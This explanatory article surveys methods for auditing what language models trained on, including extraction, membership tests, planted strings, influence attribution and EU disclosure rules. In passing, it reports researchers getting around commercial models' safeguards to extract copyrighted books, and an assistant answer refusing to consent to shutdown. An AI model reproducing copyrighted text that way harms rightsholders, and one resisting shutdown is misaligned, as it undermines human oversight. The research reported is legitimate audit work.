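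The standard test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a passage and checks whether it reproduces the next 50 exactly. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2022) found that the share of passages a model could continue rose with the logarithm of the number of copies. It also rose with model size and prompt length. In the Hubble experiment, which set copy counts at random, repetition began to show an effect on exact continuation of Wikipedia passages at 16 copies. Exact continuation is therefore a sign that a passage was repeated, but the number of copies needed varies from model to model.

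A single attempt can miss passages that a model would continue correctly only some of the time. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, instead calculated the probability of an exact 50-token continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1 percent, or one success in 1,000 attempts. Reaching that threshold requires a typical probability of about 0.87 per token, which is very high for ordinary prose.

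They moved a 100-token window through 200 books, ten characters at a time, and tested 14 open-weight models. All the books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles. The table gives the percentage of each book's text that lies within a continuation with a *p* of at least 1 percent:

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9 | 0.4 |
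| Llama 1 65B | 25.5 | 0.3 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4 | 0.3 |

All three models trained on Books3, which contains both *Sandman Slim* and *Harry Potter*. An auditor who concluded from a failed extraction that a book was absent from the training data would be wrong about *Sandman Slim* for all three models and about *Harry Potter* for Pythia.

*Harry Potter* probably has many more copies and quotations online than *Sandman Slim*, which would explain the difference between them in the Llama models. But the number of copies is only one influence. For *The Alchemist*, 49.1 percent of the text was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 3.9 percent from DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8 percent from Qwen 2.5 72B, which are about the same size. Meta may have had more copies of the book, trained on them more often, or used them later in training, but these explanations can't be distinguished from the percentages.

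The result also depends on the prompt's length. About 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80 percent with 800-token prompts.

To check for false alarms, Cooper and colleagues ran the same procedure on books published after the Llama models' training data ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no continuation came close to the 0.1 percent threshold. They also tested Phi 4, which did not train on whole copyrighted books. It could continue only a few passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, including quotations from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Phi 4 had presumably seen those quotations elsewhere. Extracting a passage from a book is therefore evidence that the passage was in the training data, though possibly from another source.

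### Books from closed models

Llama 3.1 70B has memorized *Harry Potter* so thoroughly that it wrote out almost the whole book when given the first few words. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried this with four commercial models in 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book and had it continue for as long as it would. When safeguards prevented this, the researchers often got around them.

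They counted only nearly exact stretches of at least 100 words, in the right order. By that measure, they recovered 95.8 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. The longest stretch, from Gemini, was 9,070 words. Most of their attempts on other copyrighted books recovered 10 percent or less.

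These percentages are a poor basis for comparing the companies' training data, because the settings differed between models and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. A low percentage can also be strong evidence that a book was in the training data. Grok 3 reproduced only 1.3 percent of *A Game of Thrones*, but that was about 3,700 words. GPT-4.1 reproduced no passage of that book long enough to count, though it wrote scenes with the book's characters and plot, which it could have learned from summaries and fan pages.

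As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models' training data ended. Every model failed at the first step. Every model also failed on *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance that is in Books3. It is unknown whether the commercial models had trained on that book, and the failure doesn't show whether they had.

A company can also make extraction harder without changing what a model trained on. When the New York Times sued OpenAI, it filed 100 articles that GPT-4 had allegedly memorized, with examples of nearly word-for-word output. Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, found that by May 2024 the prompts from those examples no longer produced exact copies. They suspect further training or a filter on the model's output.

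### Reproduction under ordinary prompts

Models reproduce much less training text when nobody is trying to extract it. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, measured this for three open models whose entire training corpora they could search. They counted outputs of at least 50 tokens that appeared in full in a training document. These made up 0.14 to 0.52 percent of outputs when the prompt was the start of a training document, and at most 0.03 percent when it was an everyday sentence or a sentence from an unseen source similar to the training data.

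In three of the four combinations of model and corpus, the models reproduced about as much training text, and sometimes more, when given no prompt or a single common word as when given document openings. Most of this text was software licences, code and page templates with many copies in the corpus. An auditor could collect such text from a closed model and reasonably conclude that it was common in the training data, but few auditors need to know how often a licence appeared. To find a particular passage, an auditor usually needs a prompt aimed at it.

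### Multiple-choice tests and missing words

Other tests look for weaker signs of memorisation than a model writing out a passage. *DE-COP* (2024) introduced a multiple-choice test in which a model must distinguish the original passage from three paraphrases. Because models tend to favour certain positions in a list, the tester presents the four options in all 24 possible orders and records how often the model is right.

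Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, used this test to look for signs that OpenAI had trained on paywalled technical books from O'Reilly Media. They divided 34 books into 13,962 paragraphs. GPT-4o picked the original 78 percent of the time even for books published after its training data ended, compared with 25 percent for guessing. A capable model can often tell human writing from machine paraphrase, so a high score for one book is weak evidence that the model trained on it. The researchers therefore compared scores for books published before and after the cutoff.

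For the paywalled text, GPT-4o's scores separated the earlier books from the later ones with an AUC of 0.82. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model with the same cutoff, had an AUC of 0.56, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo had 0.54. When the researchers shuffled the "before" and "after" labels 5,000 times, 1.4 percent of the shuffles gave GPT-4o an AUC as high as the real one.

However, the result depends on very few books. The GPT-4o comparison used 19 earlier books and five later ones, and the earlier book scored higher in about 78 of the 95 pairs. The 95 percent interval for the AUC runs from 0.60 to 0.96. Parts of two later books were available before the cutoff as early releases. If GPT-4o trained on those releases, the true separation between earlier and later books is larger than the study found.

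GPT-4o mini is a useful check on the dates, since a change in writing style over time should affect both models. But a smaller model also retains less, so its low score doesn't prove that style had no effect. Even if GPT-4o did train on text from these books, that text may have come from excerpts elsewhere online. One of the researchers, Tim O'Reilly, runs the company that publishes the books, and its foundation helped fund the study. Rosenblat and colleagues disclose this and call their findings preliminary.

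The test is much weaker for a single passage. Ravichander and colleagues adapted it to 600 book excerpts and ran it on GPT-3.5. Of the excerpts it flagged as memorized, 58 percent came from the books presumed to be in the training data, compared with about half expected from guessing.

The researchers' own method, *information-guided probing*, is to hide one surprising word in a passage and prompt the model to supply it. In one example, two people sit still with their "radar" humming. Few readers would guess "radar" from the rest of the sentence, so a model that supplies it was probably trained on the passage. The researchers chose the words by calculating each word's *surprisal*, or loss, with a small model, BERT. They flagged a passage if the target model recovered at least two surprising words.

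About half of the excerpts from novels were presumed to be in the training data. Of the passages the test flagged for GPT-4, 82 percent came from that half. The test found 75 percent of the excerpts presumed to be in the training data when the hidden words were characters' names, and 62 to 64 percent when BERT chose the words. It did less well on articles from the New York Times lawsuit. With 100 of those articles and 100 later CNN articles, the best version flagged 14 from the Times and six from CNN.

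The comparison texts are a problem here too. The presumed members came from popular books and the non-members from books published in 2023, so the two groups also differed in fame and date. GPT-4 could fill in a famous character's name even if it had trained only on reviews of the book. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that such differences may have affected their results.

### Models that complete text removed from their data

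A more basic difficulty with extraction is that a model can reproduce a passage that its developer deleted from the training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave the model the first 25 tokens of every document and checked whether it could produce the next 25. It completed 151,598 of these 50-token sequences. They then deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which could still complete about 40 percent of them.

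The researchers then tried broader deletions. The strictest removed any 50-token stretch that shared at least five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences. This removed about 31 percent of the corpus, compared with 0.05 percent when they deleted only exact copies. The retrained model could still complete about 1 percent of the sequences.

Most of the surviving sequences were of two kinds. After the weaker deletions, many were standard wording that websites repeat across thousands of pages, such as a genealogy site's introduction to each surname, so deleting one surname's page left the same wording on the others. After the strictest deletion, those that remained were mainly patterns that a model can continue without having memorized them, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers searched the original corpus for text similar to a random sample of the surviving sequences and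 found near-copies of every one.

So these models had not invented the passages. The problem is the usual definition of membership, which counts a text as a member if it shares a run of *n* consecutive tokens (an *n-gram*) with the training data. Suppose *n* is 3 and the text is the six tokens A B C D E F. A developer could train on "A B x D E x" and "x B C x E F", where each x is a random token. Neither version shares three consecutive tokens with the original, so the text would not count as a member, even though the two versions together contain all of it.

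Liu and colleagues showed that this works in practice. They took passages of about 1,000 characters that were too recent to be in existing models' training data and made up to 2,000 altered versions of each, replacing some tokens with random ones in some versions and randomly changing capitalization in others. After brief further training on these versions, several models could write out the original passage, and larger models generally did better. A dishonest developer could therefore report that a benchmark had no n-gram overlap with its training data even though the model could recite the questions.

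Most of this matters little to an auditor who wants to know whether a fact was in the training data, since a near-copy usually states the same fact. It matters more to a publisher that wants to prove a developer used the publisher's own file.

The objection applies much less to long passages with unpredictable wording. Suppose a model that has never seen a passage gives each token of a website's standard text a probability of 0.95, and each token of a novel 0.3. It would reproduce 25 tokens of the standard text 28 percent of the time, but 25 tokens of the novel only about once in 12 trillion attempts. Near-copies can raise the second probability enormously, because reviews and student essays may quote a famous paragraph. They are a less plausible source for 9,000 consecutive words of a novel, unless one of them contains most of the chapter. Even then, the text was in the training data in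 some form, although the auditor can't tell whose copy it was.

The experiments with deleted text used sequences of 50 or 100 tokens and models with at most 2.8 billion weights. Larger models may be better at piecing together a passage from fragments, so they could still reproduce a higher share of the deleted passages.

### Strings with a known error rate

In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that proving a model was trained on a text requires knowing the test's *false-positive rate*, the chance of a positive result for a model that was not trained on the text. To measure this rate directly, an auditor would have to retrain the closed model many times without the text. Comparing the text with later publications, as the O'Reilly study did, is not a substitute because the older and newer texts may differ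 in other ways.

Comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts doesn't solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than any other name on the list, because publication led to a lot of text about him on the web.

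Their solution is to plant a string that means nothing, so that nobody has a reason to write about it. A newspaper could make a list of 1,000 random strings, pick one by lot, and hide it in the code of its web pages. After a company releases a new model, the newspaper measures the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the company did not train on the planted string, the model's ranking has nothing to do with the draw. The planted string is then equally likely to land in any position, and the chance that it comes first is one in 1,000. In general,

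false-positive rate ≤ *k* / *N*

where *N* is the number of strings on the list and *k* is the lowest position that the newspaper would accept as proof. Accepting any of the top ten would raise the rate to one in 100. The bound holds even if the model happens to favour some strings for unrelated reasons, because the lot was no more likely to fall on those strings than on others.

As with other membership tests, the strength of a positive result depends partly on how likely the company was to have used the pages in the first place. A newspaper that planted 1,000 different strings and tested each separately should expect one false alarm.

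The ranking requires access to the model's losses. If the newspaper could see only the model's replies, it would have to get the model to write out the string. For extraction, Zhang and colleagues offer a rougher bound on the probability of a chance match, the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. With 1,000 prompts and a million equally plausible continuations, that probability is at most 1 in 1,000. A page of a novel has too many plausible continuations to count, but a website's standard text may have only two or three. The bound accounts for chance matches but not near-copies, so it doesn't fully solve the problem of deleted text.

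### How many copies a planted string needs

A low false-positive rate is of little use if the model retains no trace of the string. *Copyright traps* are invented sentences that a rights holder adds to a work to detect its use. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus and colleagues hid traps in books and trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on those books. Medium-length traps were undetectable after 100 repetitions. Longer traps repeated 1,000 times were detected with an AUC of 0.75, which is well short of proving that any single trap was in the training data.

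Repeated text can be detected from fewer copies in larger models. In *Proving Membership in LLM Pretraining Data via Data Watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) could reliably detect long random codes already in BLOOM-176B's training data if the codes occurred at least 90 times. For ordinary book passages in the 8B Hubble model, 64 copies were enough, but the trace would probably be weaker with a larger training corpus.

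A developer's deduplication software can also easily remove exact copies of a string. One way to avoid this is to plant near-copies, which Shilov and colleagues found left almost as strong a trace as exact copies.

A *data watermark* spreads the signal through ordinary text instead of putting it in one string. In Zhang and colleagues' version, a secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the software that writes the text favours green words. A model trained on enough of this text will also use slightly too many green words. Zhang and colleagues report that detection works when as little as 5 percent of the training text carries the watermark. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, that would be 750 billion tokens, about twice the size of the Pile and more than any single newspaper could supply. The method is more realistic for a small fine-tuning dataset.

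Benchmark developers plant *canary strings* in their files so that model developers can find the files and remove them from training data. BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests, uses a fixed random identifier. If a model can recite the identifier without having looked it up, its training data almost certainly contained it. But the data may not have included the test questions, because people also quote the identifier in articles about contamination. A model that can't recite the identifier may still have trained on the questions, because its developer could have deleted only the identifier.

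Planting a string has to happen before the developer collects the data, so it can't help with a model that already exists. A positive result shows only that the string was in the training data. A newspaper that plants a string knows how many copies it published, but not how many remained after filtering or how many times the model processed them.

In principle, a publisher could learn more by planting different strings at 10, 100 and 1,000 copies and checking which ones a later model retained. This would show roughly how many copies the model needs to retain a random string from that publisher's pages. It would not show how often the training data named Will Smith's mother, because her name appears on many websites in differently worded sentences.

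## Attribution of answers to training documents

An auditor often starts with a model's answer and wants to know where in the training data it came from. Researchers use "attribution" both for finding text in the corpus that matches the answer and for estimating which documents caused the model to give it. These two tasks can identify different documents, because a document can match an answer without having affected it, or affect it without containing it.

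### Finding text that matches

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that compares an OLMo model's answer with all the text the model trained on, including the later training stages. For the largest model that is 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. The tool works in five steps:

1. It finds every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data, and drops any stretch that is part of a longer match. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence or cut a word in half.
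2. It multiplies together the overall frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and excerpts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that favours documents sharing the rarer words of the question and answer.

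The first step is fast because infini-gram's suffix array lists the corpus's suffixes in alphabetical order. In the nine-word corpus from earlier, "the cat slept" does not occur, but it would sort between "the cat saw the …" and "the dog and the …". The longest match must be with one of these two neighbours, so a single search shows that it is "the cat". The second step favours unusual wording over length. If five words each make up 2 percent of all text, the product of their frequencies is about three in a billion. For two words that each occur once in 100,000 words, it is one in ten billion, so the tool ranks the two rare words higher. Processing an answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds.

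The display shows at most ten documents, so a phrase with 11 copies looks the same as one with 11,000. An auditor who wants the count has to look up the phrase in infini-gram. The documents may also be about something else, as when a match for "was born in Philadelphia" comes from a page about a different person. GPT-4o gave the top document an average relevance score of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it.

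OLMoTrace searches for exact matches, so it misses text with small changes in wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code with renamed variables. It did well on excerpts of 7 tokens but poorly on those longer than 15, because each new name splits a long match into short pieces that many documents share.

Even text that a model writes with confidence may have no exact match in the training data. In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) had Pythia-6.9B continue excerpts from Wikipedia articles on cryptography, drugs, genetics and nuclear physics. They selected the passages where every token had a probability of at least 0.9, cut them into overlapping windows of six tokens, and searched for each window in the Pile. Of the 4,701 windows, 41 percent had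 an exact match. The share was 67 percent for drugs, which have long, fixed names, and 25 percent for nuclear physics.

Some of the other 59 percent may be in the corpus even though the search found no match. The index used a different tokenizer from Pythia's, so a search can miss a window that begins or ends inside a word. A model can also be confident because it is repeating its prompt, as it was in 21 percent of the windows. But if most of the windows without a match are in fact absent from the corpus, high confidence in a phrase is poor evidence that the phrase was there at all, let alone many times.

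### Estimating what caused an answer

The direct way to measure a document's effect is to retrain the model without it and compare the answers. Doing this for each document takes far too much computation, so researchers estimate the result with *influence functions*, a technique from statistics. Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied the technique to models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023).

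The idea is to give one document slightly more weight in training and work out how the model would change. Let *f* be the log probability of the answer, *L*(*z*) the loss on document *z*, and θ the model's weights. The influence of the document on the answer is

−∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ)

The symbol ∇ stands for a gradient, a list of how fast a quantity changes as each weight increases. *H*, the *Hessian*, is a table of how fast the gradient of the total training loss changes as the weights change. Its inverse converts the gradient of the loss on the document into the amount each weight would change.

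Suppose a model has only one weight. Increasing it raises the log probability of the answer at a rate of 3 and lowers the document's loss at a rate of 2, and *H* is 4. The influence is −3 × ¼ × (−2), or 1.5. In a corpus of 1,000 documents, adding another copy of this one would raise the log probability by about 1.5/1,000, or 0.0015. If *H* were 40, the effect would be a tenth as large, because moving the weight would raise the loss on the rest of the corpus more steeply.

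A real model's Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. With 8 billion weights, that is 64 quintillion entries, too many to store or invert. The Hessian may also have no inverse, because many settings of the weights can fit the data equally well and developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds the layer's table from two much smaller ones. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, this replaces 256 trillion entries with two tables of 16 million each. They also added a small constant that keeps the weights close to their final values. The result estimates the effect of slightly nudging the finished model, which can differ from the effect of leaving a document out from the start.

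The document gradients also require a lot of computation. Scoring an entire corpus for one question takes about as much as training the model, according to *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024).

### Influential documents that do not state the fact

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, made it practical to search a whole corpus. Their method, TrackStar, compresses each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers, which can be stored and reused for every question. It gives less weight to the parts of the gradient that all the questions share, and scales every gradient to the same length so that long passages don't dominate. It then scores each passage by how similar its gradient is to the question's. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters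 on C4, which had 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages, and ranked all the passages for each of 5,415 facts. The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes.

They checked the ten highest-ranked passages in two ways. First, they used another model to judge whether any of them stated the fact. Second, they trained the finished model for one more step on each passage and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. For comparison, they did the same with BM25 and with Gecko, a model that compares texts by meaning:

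| Method | Facts with a passage in the top ten that states them | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5 percent | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 82.6 percent | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5 percent | 2.11 points |

Text search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but a training step on TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer more than twice as much. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, training on sentences known to state the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, and training on TrackStar's choices raised it by 0.90 points. Measuring the change in probability favours TrackStar somewhat, because a training step follows the same kind of gradient that TrackStar compares. It also shows only how much the finished model would learn from a passage, which may be little if the model learned the fact from that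 passage much earlier in training.

Many of the influential passages seem to have helped the model guess. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have relied on a link between Ethiopian names and Ethiopian cities. For a question about where Cadillac was founded, the top passage was an advertisement for a comedy podcast, which looks like an error. Chang and colleagues found that more of the top passages stated the fact when models were larger or trained longer, so the gap between influential and fact-stating passages may be smaller in frontier models.

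For reasoning questions, the influential documents rarely contain the answer. Ruis and colleagues ranked 5 million documents by their influence on the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. The answer to a factual question appeared in the top 500 documents for 55 percent of questions with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger one, which was asked more obscure questions. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4 percent and zero. The top documents tended to show a method, such as code that calculates the slope of a line, and the same documents were influential whatever numbers the question used. Counting how often a corpus contains "3 × 7 = 21" would therefore reveal little about why a model can do the calculation.

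The 5 million documents contained 2.5 billion tokens, a small sample of the training data. A random sample of that size would have a 67 percent chance of not containing Caroline Bright's name if the name occurred as often as it does in the Pile. Some of the missing answers to factual questions may have been outside the sample.

### Accuracy against retraining

The usual test of these estimates is the *linear datamodeling score*. Researchers retrain a model on many random subsets of the data. For each subset, they add up the scores of the documents in it to predict how the retrained model will do on a question, then compute the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual results. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, compared four methods on a small GPT-2 model that they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, with 400 retrained models:

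| Method | What it uses | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step of the training run | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | Several checkpoints from the run | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | The finished model | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | The finished model, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

MAGIC works backwards through the whole training run, so only someone who can repeat the run can use it. The methods an outsider could apply to an open-weight model, which need only the finished model, did much worse. MAGIC predicted the retraining results almost perfectly, so random variation between runs can't explain the other methods' low scores.

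Such variation does matter in other tests. If λ is the variance from random differences between runs divided by the variance from changing the data, and each subset gets *R* runs, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/*R*)

The estimate of λ for GPT-2 on similar text is about 0.39, which would lower a score from single runs by 15 percent. Correcting for this lets researchers reach the same accuracy with between a fifth and half as many retrained models. That is still far too many retrainings for a commercial-sized model, so nobody knows how accurate the scores are at that scale.

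### Why influence is not frequency

Even a perfect estimate of each document's influence would not show how many copies of a fact the training data contained. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes a case with four groups of training data, in which a model succeeds only if it has trained on group 1 or 2 and also on group 3 or 4. When all four groups are present, removing any one changes nothing, so each has no influence by itself, but removing groups 1 and 2 together makes the model fail.

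Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that the gradient of the usual loss contains a factor of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model already gives the correct token. A document that the model predicts well therefore gets a low score, which can happen when the document states a fact that was repeated often in training.

Suppose a corpus contains many copies of a standard biography that names Caroline Bright as Will Smith's mother, and one unusual family history that also names her. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each document's score be 1 − *p* for the word "Bright", and suppose that ten times as many copies make 1 − *p* ten times smaller:

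| Documents | *p* for "Bright" | Score of each | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 copies of the biography | 0.99 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 10,000 copies of the biography | 0.999 | 0.001 | 10 |
| 1 family history | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The family history ranks first in both corpora, with 80 times the score of a single biography in one and 800 times in the other. An auditor who looked only at the top of the list might conclude that the model learned the fact from one obscure page. Adding up the scores would correct that mistake, but the total is the same for 1,000 copies as for 10,000. The low score for each copy is correct, since deleting one of 1,000 copies would hardly change the model.

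Yu and colleagues tested the effect of repetition by fine-tuning a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, each stated in 1 to 50 differently worded documents. They measured what share of a fact's *N* documents each attribution method ranked in its top *N*. As *N* rose from 1 to 50, that share fell from about 90 percent to below 10 percent for TRAK, an older method related to TrackStar, and from 70 to 45 percent for EK-FAC.

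Much of that decline came from the scoring. When Yu and colleagues removed the factor of 1 − *p* and scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens instead of all of them, several methods found nearly every document for one of the study's two kinds of fact. Together, the changes also improved EK-FAC's results on an outside set of facts. Deleting the documents it ranked highest and retraining the model then lowered accuracy by 46 percent, compared with 30 percent before the changes. With such a method, an auditor could in principle count the documents behind a fact. But this requires access to the corpus, and plain BM25, which doesn't use the model, also found most of the documents in Yu and colleagues' tests.

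TrackStar's results on natural text also suggest that influence does not rise steadily with frequency. Close to 40 percent of the top passages stated the fact when it had 100 to 1,000 co-occurrences in C4, but the share was lower for facts with more than 10,000. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model learned these common facts early, leaving little gradient by the end of training. However, some of the most frequent "facts" were faulty questions, such as which country "City" is in.

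Word order is another reason that counts and influence differ. Grosse and colleagues found that a passage had almost no influence unless the words related to the question came before those related to the answer. The sentence "Caroline Bright is the mother of Will Smith" adds one to the co-occurrence count, but by this measure it would do little to help a model answer "Who is Will Smith's mother?"

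### Using an open model as a substitute

All of these methods need a list of candidate documents, and those based on influence also need the model's gradients. An auditor who sees only a closed model's replies has neither. With an open-weight model, the auditor can compute gradients but still lacks the training documents. If the auditor ranks substitute documents instead, one will always come first, even if the model never trained on any of them. *DataDignity* (2026) tests ways of finding the source of an answer. It avoids this problem by using invented articles as candidates and training each model on them first.

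One workaround is to ask an open model such as OLMo the same question and trace the answer to documents in that model's training corpus. The result applies to the closed model only if the closed corpus contains the same documents, or close copies, in similar proportions, and the two models respond to those documents in similar ways.

There is some evidence that a substitute model can respond to training data much as the target model does. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that changes to the training data had very similar effects on large models and on models up to 175 times smaller, though models 370 times smaller predicted the effects poorly. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025), attribution scores from a GPT-2 model before fine-tuning predicted the effects of the fine-tuning data slightly better than scores from the fine-tuned model.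 But in both studies the researchers knew what data the target model had trained on, and in the second the substitute was an earlier version of the target.

Models from different developers may be less alike. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families and found that they often agreed on an answer but relied on different parts of the prompt to reach it. The gap between these two kinds of agreement was smaller when the comparison took account of the correct answer, which suggests that the models' predictions matched partly because they picked the same answers, not because they were equally confident in them. The study did not cover training documents, but its findings are a reason not to assume that two models learned a fact from the same source just because both get it right.

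The bigger problem is that no test on open models can show that a document was in a closed corpus. Even if it was, its frequency there could be very different, just as the frequency of the Sherlock Holmes sentence differed greatly between OLMo-mix and the Pile. Tracing an open model's answer is more useful for finding documents to test for in the closed model. If the trace leads to a particular web page, the auditor can check whether the closed model will reproduce the page's wording or repeat an error found only there.

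### Attribution by developers

Developers can apply these methods to their own corpora, and a few have published results. Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, looked for the training passages that most influenced an answer in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 52 billion weights, the most influential passage came from a novel in which a spaceship's crew has to leave behind its computer, Hal. For a model with 810 million weights, the top passages merely shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". The researchers could search only a fraction of the pretraining data, so they probably missed more influential passages. They also found that influence was usually spread over many passages, which is evidence against typical answers being copied from a handful of sources.

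Ruis and colleagues also used private data, and released the documents in which they found answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins because of the small incentives that shape a model's behaviour. Counting documents about goblins would not reveal that kind of cause.

None of these publications reports how many times a fact appeared in the training data. A developer with access to the corpus could find out with an ordinary search, using a tiny fraction of the compute needed to calculate influence.

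## Developer disclosures and inspection of the data

The main disclosure laws, in the European Union and California, require developers to describe their training data in general terms, but not to report how often a fact appears in it. Lawyers in copyright cases have searched some of the data itself.

### The European template

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2, 2027. The EU's AI Office has enforced it since August 2, 2026, and fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The summary has to cover every stage of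 training. For each kind of data, the developer must publish the following:

| Kind of data | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Name, link and, if it used only part, how it chose that part |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are already public, otherwise a general description |
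| Its own web crawls | Crawler names, dates, types of website, and the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content |
| User data | Whether it used any, and from which products |
| Synthetic data | Which models generated it |
| Anything else, such as books it scanned | A description in words |

The developer also reports whether the text left after filtering comes to under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. It does not have to disclose the exact mix of sources, because the Commission wanted to protect trade secrets.

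These ranges are too wide to convert a relative frequency into a count. Caroline Bright's name occurs 0.16 times per billion tokens in the Pile. At that rate, a corpus in the middle range could contain it anywhere from 0 to 1,600 times, and one in the top range would contain it at least 1,600 times. Maynard, who collects the published summaries, compared eleven and found six models in the top range and five in the middle. Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro are in the same range as an open model with three billion weights.

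The date the developer last collected data is more useful. If that was March 2026, an article from May 2026 was not in the training data unless the developer keeps training the model on new text, which the form also covers.

### What a list of domains is worth

An auditor might find 200 pages stating a fact on one website in a public crawl and want to know whether a closed model's developer used that website. If the domain is on the developer's list, the developer's crawlers collected a relatively large amount from the site and at least some of it went into training. The public crawl is then a fair guide to what the developer had available, but not to how often the fact appeared in training, because the developer may have discarded some of the 200 pages and repeated others.

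A domain's absence from the list is harder to interpret. The site may be too small for the top 10 percent. If a domain's size were inversely proportional to its rank, the largest million of ten million domains would hold about 86 percent of the text, but an obscure fact could easily be in the other 14 percent. The list also leaves out pages the developer got from someone else's crawl, such as Common Crawl, and articles it licensed. A newspaper's domain could therefore be missing even though the developer trained on the newspaper's entire archive. The Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they used content from an unlisted domain, but this is voluntary.

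OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra shows how little an auditor may learn from a disclosure. Its list of large public datasets is one sentence, which says the training data includes text from Common Crawl. It describes the other public datasets only in general terms, such as reference materials, scientific content and source code. This confirms that counts from Common Crawl are relevant to the model, which was previously only a plausible assumption. But the sentence doesn't identify which monthly crawls OpenAI used, and counts can differ greatly between them.

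The list may also be incomplete. Under the template, a public dataset is large if it makes up more than 3 percent of the public data of its type. OpenAI ticked the boxes for public text, image, video and audio datasets, but named no large dataset of images, video or audio. If the list is complete, OpenAI used at least 34 public image datasets, none of them bigger than 3 percent of the total. That is possible, but an incomplete list seems more likely. If so, an auditor can't assume that Common Crawl was the only large public source of text either. OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 contain the same sentence about Common Crawl, so an auditor can't tell from comparing them whether the mix changed.

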